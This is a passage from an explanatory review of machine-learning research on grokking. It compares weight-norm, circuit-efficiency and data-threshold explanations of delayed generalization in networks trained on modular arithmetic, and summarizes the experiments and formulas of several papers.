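Miller's team also found grokking in Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict a new value from its similarity to known examples. In one of these, they could map the whole space of settings, and they saw no clear sign of the spherical zone of good solutions that *Omnigrok* assumes. They propose a more general explanation, in which a model groks when complex solutions that fit the data are easy to reach, simple ones are harder to reach, and some penalty on complexity slowly moves the model toward the simple ones. Weight norm is then one of several measures of complexity. The linear regression and the Gaussian-process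 classifiers stopped grokking when Miller's team removed the penalty. These cases support *Omnigrok*'s claim that grokking needs regularization, although Kumar's networks show that it doesn't always.

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replaced weight decay with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which favors having few nonzero weights. They also tried a penalty that favors low-rank matrices, meaning matrices built from a few simple patterns. Both penalties produced grokking on addition modulo 97. Under the absolute-value penalty, the network generalized even though the ordinary weight norm grew.

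### Are small weights enough?

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, compared networks with equal norms but different connections. They trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalized, then removed the 60 percent of its weights closest to zero. They reset the remaining weights to their original random values and retrained this sparse network. It generalized almost as soon as it fitted its training data.

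The sparse network generalized sooner because of which connections it kept, not because of its smaller starting norm or its sparsity alone. When the researchers shrank all the weights of a full network until its starting norm matched the sparse network's, it still took much longer to generalize. Networks that were equally sparse, but pruned before any training, did no better than the full network.

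This shows that networks with the same starting norm can have very different delays. But the sparse network's connections came from a network that had already solved the task, so it began with information that an ordinary network has to learn. The comparison also matched the norms only at the start, and all the networks ended with similar norms, as *Omnigrok* would predict.

Minegishi and colleagues also took a network that had memorized its training examples and raised its test accuracy to 92 percent just by choosing which weights to remove, leaving the others unchanged. They see this as evidence that structure matters more than norm, but removing weights also lowers the norm, so the experiment doesn't separate the two.

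Notsawo and colleagues show more clearly that a small norm is not enough for generalization, since it helps only when the solution that generalizes also has a small norm. They tried to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. Infinitely many lists fit the measurements. Weight decay leads to the one with the smallest norm, which usually spreads its values over many entries and is wrong. The error dropped abruptly as the norm fell, much as in grokking, but training never recovered the right list. Training with a penalty on absolute values did recover it, after a long delay.

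### Does the norm set the timing?

*Omnigrok*'s most successful prediction, that the delay is proportional to 1/γ, where γ is the strength of weight decay, is weak evidence for its mechanism because other explanations give the same relationship. Notsawo and colleagues proved that the delay is proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength) for a broad class of penalties, provided the penalty favors solutions that generalize. Kumar and colleagues get the same dependence on γ from the effect of weight decay on the features, which change at a rate proportional to γ.

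Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, worked out in more detail how weight decay could drive feature learning. Weight decay prevents a network from fitting its training targets exactly, even after all its answers are correct. For a network with one hidden layer, while its features stay roughly fixed, the fraction of each component of the target that remains as error is

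$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda + 2\lambda}$$

where λ is the weight decay, suitably scaled, and Λ measures how easily the current features can produce that component. With λ = 0.01, a component with Λ = 1 keeps an error of about 2 percent, while one with Λ = 0.02 keeps an error of 50 percent. The leftover error is therefore largest where the features are worst, and it can drive them to improve. This resembles *Omnigrok*'s edge, where weight decay also keeps the training loss from vanishing and the remaining loss improves the embeddings.

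The theory predicts that the delay is proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay) and that too much weight decay prevents generalization. Pracher and colleagues confirmed both predictions on modular addition, using an 84 by 90 grid of the two settings, and found the same timing in a transformer. Their derivation assumes that the leftover error strengthens the useful features, which the equations alone do not guarantee. They also point out that linear models with fixed features can show the same timing, so one can't tell from the timing whether a network is learning features.

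Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, took a more direct approach and measured the norm when each network generalized. They used five networks of equal width trained on addition modulo 97, with one run each. The root-mean-square weight at that moment averaged 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032. They concluded that there is a threshold norm, and that other choices determine how fast a network reaches it.

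Manir and Rupa's main example is a pair of networks with different activation functions, the nonlinear functions that neurons apply. The two networks generalized at almost the same norm, but one took 6.9 times as long. But the faster network had twice the weight decay, and at equal weight decay the ratio in their data is about 3.3. The five norms ranged from 0.016 to 0.025, which is a fairly wide band for a threshold.

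Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) went further by controlling the norm in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. When they left the norm free, networks learning addition modulo 59 generalized at a norm of about 55, whether they trained on 30 or 65 percent of the pairs. But this value fell from 63 to 49 as weight decay rose from γ = 0.3 to γ = 3, so the task alone does not determine it.

They then let networks memorize their examples and, from that point on, rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm constant.

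| Norm held at | Relative to the usual norm at generalization | Median steps to generalize |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks generalized at all of these norms, so no single norm is required, but the norm had a large effect on how long generalization took. Up to about 1.25 times the usual norm, the time grew exponentially, roughly doubling with each extra 10 percent. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened it by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the norm. At the highest norm, none of the 16 runs had generalized by step 20,000, and a few still had not by the limit of 30,000 steps. Someone running a short experiment could easily mistake this delay for a failure to generalize.

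This supports *Omnigrok*'s claim about timing but undercuts its explanation. A network held at a constant norm still generalizes late, so its delay can't be the time the norm takes to fall. The result also casts some doubt on the right-hand side of the U. *Omnigrok* drew that curve from networks held at a fixed norm, and some of the high test losses on that side may come from networks that would have generalized with more training.

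Only a lasting change in the norm had much effect on the delay. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once and then let training continue freely, the norm drifted back and the delay stayed within about 15 percent of normal. Starting from small weights didn't speed up generalization either, for the same reason. So on this task, the starting norm in *Omnigrok*'s formula predicts the delay poorly. The speedup at low norms looked just like the effect of stronger weight decay, but the slowdown at high norms did not, because weight decay can only push the norm down.

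The exponential rule has limits. On addition modulo 31, networks held at 0.85 times their usual norm memorized the examples but did not generalize in the time allowed. A small attention model followed the rule, with an exponent about twice as large, only after the researchers removed layer normalization, a standard transformer component that rescales signals inside the network. With layer normalization in place, the size of most weights does not determine the size of the output, and holding any one group of weights at a high norm delayed generalization by at most a factor of two.

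## What decides how much training data a network needs to generalize?

The best-supported answer is that a network needs enough data to make memorizing less efficient than learning the rule. The amount also depends on how long the network trains and on its initial weights. Liu and colleagues instead proposed in 2022 that the network needs enough data to determine the right representation.

### Enough data to fix the representation

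For ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues predicted that a random training set is likely to force the numbers' embeddings into an evenly spaced line once it contains about 40 percent of the 55 sums.

A well-chosen training set can be much smaller. In an example with the numbers 0 to 5, Liu and colleagues use eight of the 21 sums to fix the line, but they list 2 + 4 twice, so seven are enough.

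The theory doesn't imply a constant percentage either. This follows from the paper's equations, although the paper doesn't make the argument itself. If a network learns to add the numbers 0 to 9 by training on the ten sums that equal 9 or 10, all sums equal to 9 must land on one point, and all sums equal to 10 on another. Going from 3 + 6 to 4 + 6 moves from the first point to the second, so the step from $E_3$ to $E_4$ equals the step between those points. The same holds for every other pair of neighboring numbers, so the embeddings are evenly spaced on a line. In general, p sums can fix p embeddings. For p = 100, that is 100 of 5,050 sums, or about 2 percent. Random training sets need more, but the required share should still fall as p grows, because the number of embeddings grows with p and the number of sums with p².

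### Enough data to make memorizing expensive

At Google DeepMind, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, looked instead at the competition between two kinds of circuit, one that memorizes the training examples and one that generalizes. A circuit is efficient if it produces high output scores from small weights. Efficiency matters because training with weight decay minimizes a sum of two terms:

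$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term measures the error on the training examples. It keeps falling as the scores of the correct answers rise, even after every answer is right, so it favors larger weights. The second term is weight decay with strength α, which favors smaller weights. An efficient circuit reduces the first term more for each unit of weight norm, so training strengthens it and weakens an inefficient one.

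On this account, grokking depends on three conditions. The network can fit its data with either a memorizing or a generalizing circuit, the generalizing circuit is more efficient, and training builds it more slowly. The network therefore memorizes first and later shifts its weight norm to the generalizing circuit.

Varma and colleagues showed in a simulation that these ingredients are sufficient. They replaced the circuits with two fixed lookup tables and let training adjust only the weight on each. When the memorizing table needed twice the norm and grew faster, the test loss fell late, as in grokking. When the generalizing table needed more norm instead, the test loss never fell. When both tables grew equally fast, there was no delay. The simulation can't show that real networks contain these ingredients, but Nanda had already reverse-engineered a network and found a generalizing circuit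 that kept growing long after the network fitted its training data.

The critical training size is the dataset size at which a generalizing circuit and a memorizing circuit are equally efficient. When the training set grows by one example, the generalizing circuit already gives the right answer and can stay as it is, but the memorizing circuit needs more weight norm to store the example. Memorizing therefore becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while generalizing does not. With only a handful of examples, memorizing probably takes less weight norm. The critical size should not depend on the strength of weight decay, because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on weight norm equally for both circuits.

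### Four predictions

Varma and colleagues tested four predictions on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible inputs.

They first checked how efficiency changes with dataset size. To get networks that only memorize, they trained on random answers, which follow no rule. To get networks that only generalize, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks whose output came almost entirely from the trigonometric circuit. As the dataset grew, memorizing networks needed a larger weight norm to reach the same output score, while generalizing networks needed the same norm at every size. Efficiency also varied a lot with the random initialization, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones.

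The second prediction was that a network can lose its ability to generalize. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole addition table, then continued training them on only a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy dropped sharply to nearly zero, though the networks still answered all their training examples correctly. The researchers had only removed examples, so this differs from the forgetting that often happens when neural networks train on something new.

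The third prediction was that the strength of weight decay would not affect how much a network forgets. The accuracy curves for different strengths almost coincided, as they did on most of the other tasks they tried. This is the most impressive of the four results, because weight decay drives the whole process in their theory and strongly affects how long grokking takes.

The fourth result is semi-grokking, a late rise to moderate test accuracy. Under the theory, this can happen near the critical dataset size but doesn't have to, because training could also settle on one circuit. Varma and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 examples. At least six of the 200 networks clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training, and the main example reached 83 percent test accuracy.

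Many other runs paused at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalized fully with more training. The evidence for a lasting balance between two circuits is therefore weaker than the evidence for ungrokking.

The critical size also depended on the starting point. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70 percent accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already generalized kept about that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. In an appendix, Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept" for this reason. On small datasets, the networks that had already generalized also ended with a lower training loss than the others. So a network can fail to generalize because training has not found the better solution, even though one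 exists.

### How these sizes compare with 0.4

The semi-grokking runs used 12 to 16 percent of the possible inputs, compared with 40 percent in the 2022 paper. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because Varma and colleagues count 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as two examples, while Liu and colleagues count them as one. A random 12 to 16 percent of the ordered pairs includes about 22 to 29 percent of the unordered pairs. That is still well below 40 percent, yet some of these networks generalized fully.

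The tasks also differ, since only one wraps around. So the comparison doesn't refute the 2022 prediction for ordinary addition with ten numbers. It does show that the 0.4 threshold isn't universal, and Liu and colleagues had themselves found a threshold near 0.5 for permutations.

### Can the 2022 theory explain semi-grokking and ungrokking?

Varma and colleagues object that the 2022 theory "does not explain semi-grokking." The objection is only partly right, because that theory does allow partial accuracy. Suppose the training set for the numbers 0 to 5 contains 0 + 4, 1 + 3, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 0 + 5. The conditions on the embeddings then imply

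$$E_0 + E_5 = E_2 + E_3$$

so the model can answer 2 + 3, which it has not seen. Nothing fixes the remaining sums, and the theory guarantees only six correct answers out of 21.

However, the 2022 theory contains no memorizing circuit that could compete with the structured representation. In the theory, accuracy stays partial because the data don't fully determine the representation. But one of Varma's runs, trained on 1,532 examples, stayed at about 55 percent test accuracy for ten million epochs and then rose to 100 percent on the same data. A lack of data therefore can't explain the pause, and the theory could attribute it only to embeddings that settle very slowly.

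Ungrokking is harder for the effective theory to explain. Neither paper makes this argument, but it relies only on the effective loss. Embeddings evenly spaced along a line satisfy every condition that the full dataset imposes, so they also satisfy the conditions imposed by any subset of it. The effective loss is zero in both cases and doesn't move the embeddings, so removing examples should leave the representation intact.

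Liu and colleagues developed their theory for ordinary addition, while the ungrokking experiments used modular addition and other tasks, where a line is not the right structure, so the results do not refute the theory for ordinary addition. The theory also leaves out the decoder, which could change while the embeddings stay the same. A fair test would train the toy model until its embeddings form a line and then shrink its training set. But for the networks researchers usually study, the circuit efficiency theory predicted an effect that the 2022 theory gives no reason to expect.

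### What circuit efficiency leaves open

Varma and colleagues consider *Omnigrok*'s findings on ordinary tasks, such as recognizing digits, consistent with their theory. They expect efficient generalizing circuits to exist for these tasks too, and very large starting weights make those circuits slow to learn, which is the remaining condition their theory requires. For arithmetic, they think something other than large starting weights makes the generalizing circuit slow to learn, but they do not know what.

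That ingredient is sometimes absent. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained transformers of many sizes on half of a modular division table. Small networks often generalized without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the data. Song and Ye attribute this to how slowly small networks memorize. They measured how long each network took to memorize random answers and found that the time roughly triples whenever the data fill another tenth of the network's capacity. A small network can therefore learn the rule before it finishes memorizing. In their account, more data makes memorizing slower, whereas in Varma's, more data means that memorizing requires a larger weight norm. Both could be true, but speed can explain a missing delay without comparing weight norms.

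Varma and colleagues also leave open why grokking takes so much longer as the dataset shrinks. The 2022 theory does better here, at least in its toy task, because its grokking rate falls to zero at the critical size. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a rule to networks learning modular addition and division, in which halving the data roughly quadruples the time to generalize. This rule gives a finite time for any amount of data, so it can't hold all the way down to a critical size.

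The DeepMind team considers grokking without weight decay the largest gap in its theory. The theory depends on some pressure toward small weights, but networks sometimes grok without weight decay, though more slowly. The team suggests that gradient descent itself also favors efficient circuits and that this effect adds to that of weight decay, which would explain why weaker weight decay delays grokking without always preventing it. The team did not test this idea, and it fits poorly with the networks that grok while their weight norm rises.

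### Do larger tables need the same share of data?

Theory suggests that the required share of all pairs falls as the modulus p grows. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, proved that a network in lazy training, where its features barely change, needs a fixed share of the pairs to generalize on modular addition. Once its features can change, it can generalize from far fewer. Their experiments support a requirement of about $p^{5/3}$ examples, a shrinking share of the $p^2$ pairs.

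Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, derived a smaller number, about p log p. In this theory, each neuron climbs a landscape shaped by the training data, and the peaks are the features it can learn. With enough data, the peaks are single frequencies, which generalize, but with too little, they can be memorized examples. This offers another explanation of ungrokking, since removing data after a network has generalized changes the peaks.

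Near the boundary, both kinds of peak can exist, and the learning rate affects which one the network reaches. With 20 percent of the pairs modulo 127, Tian's networks generalized at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorized at 0.005. Tian sees the theory as a foundation for circuit efficiency. It also retains part of the 2022 idea, since the data matter through the structures they support. The proofs cover only simplified two-layer networks, but in experiments the share of pairs needed to generalize fell roughly as predicted.

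In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026), Bi, Zhang and colleagues found no such fall. They asked whether grokking is a true phase transition, like water freezing, or only a steep but gradual change. A steep curve at one size can't settle this, so physicists compare systems of different sizes, because a true transition becomes sharper as the system grows. Bi and colleagues used p as the size and trained 50 transformers for each combination of p and training share. They measured how strongly the variation in each network's internal representations was concentrated in its five main directions.

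The change sharpened as p grew, and curves for different p crossed at nearly the same share of the data, 39 percent in a broad search and 42 percent in a finer one. The differences between random starts also kept growing with p, whereas they should level off if the change is gradual. This is good evidence for a transition, although Bi and colleagues tested only one simple formula for a gradual change as the alternative. They could not tell whether the network passes through the transition continuously or jumps from one state to the other.

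Bi and colleagues' result matches the 2022 paper's 0.4, but probably by coincidence. They count ordered pairs, and 40 percent of those covers about 64 percent of the sums in at least one order.

It is also hard to reconcile with the theories. By Mohamadi's estimate, the required share should halve between p = 53 and p = 397, the range of the experiments, and by Tian's it should fall to a fifth. The conflict may arise because training ended before the networks with large tables could generalize. Every network trained for at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples each. At a 40 percent share, that is more than 10,000 passes through the data for p = 53 but only about 320 for p = 397.

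### Below the critical size

Other reported thresholds also depend on how long the networks were trained. *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) claimed that generalization on modular addition is impossible below a critical size of about 25 percent of the pairs. Varma's networks had already generalized with about half as much data when trained for millions of epochs.

| Experiment on modular addition | Share of ordered pairs near the threshold | Training |
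|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | 39 to 42% | Up to 40,000 steps |
| Singh and colleagues | About 25% | Up to 30,000 iterations |
| Varma and colleagues, semi-grokking | 12 to 16% | Millions of epochs |
| Varma and colleagues, ungrokking to about 70% accuracy | 6 to 8% | Starts from a network that generalizes |

More importantly, Singh and colleagues found that a network needs fewer examples if each one carries more information. They trained a "teacher" network on addition modulo 113 until it generalized. A "student" then learned addition modulo 107 from 20 percent of the pairs, partly by imitating the probabilities the teacher assigned to different answers. Students trained without the teacher failed to generalize in 30,000 iterations, while those trained with it generalized quickly, even without weight decay and while their weight norm rose.

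This fits the 2022 definition fairly well, since the teacher's probabilities could help determine the representation. It also means that weight decay cannot have favored the generalizing solution in those students. But the teacher had already solved a closely related task, so the experiment gives little evidence about how a network finds the rule by itself.

The threshold also depends on the task. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with about 12,000 parameters to compute (a × b + c × d) modulo 8 or 10. Both tasks had the same 10,000 possible inputs. With 2,000 training examples, all ten runs generalized on the modulo 8 task, but only four of ten did on the modulo 10 task. With 3,000 examples, every run on both tasks generalized. Changing the formula to (a + b) × (c + d) made little difference, so the number of possible answers mattered more than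 the formula.

Ootani also found that near the threshold, tiny rounding differences can decide whether a run succeeds. Changing only the number of processor threads reversed the outcome of 49 out of 300 runs, though the overall success rate stayed about the same. A single run near the threshold is therefore very weak evidence of how much data a network needs.
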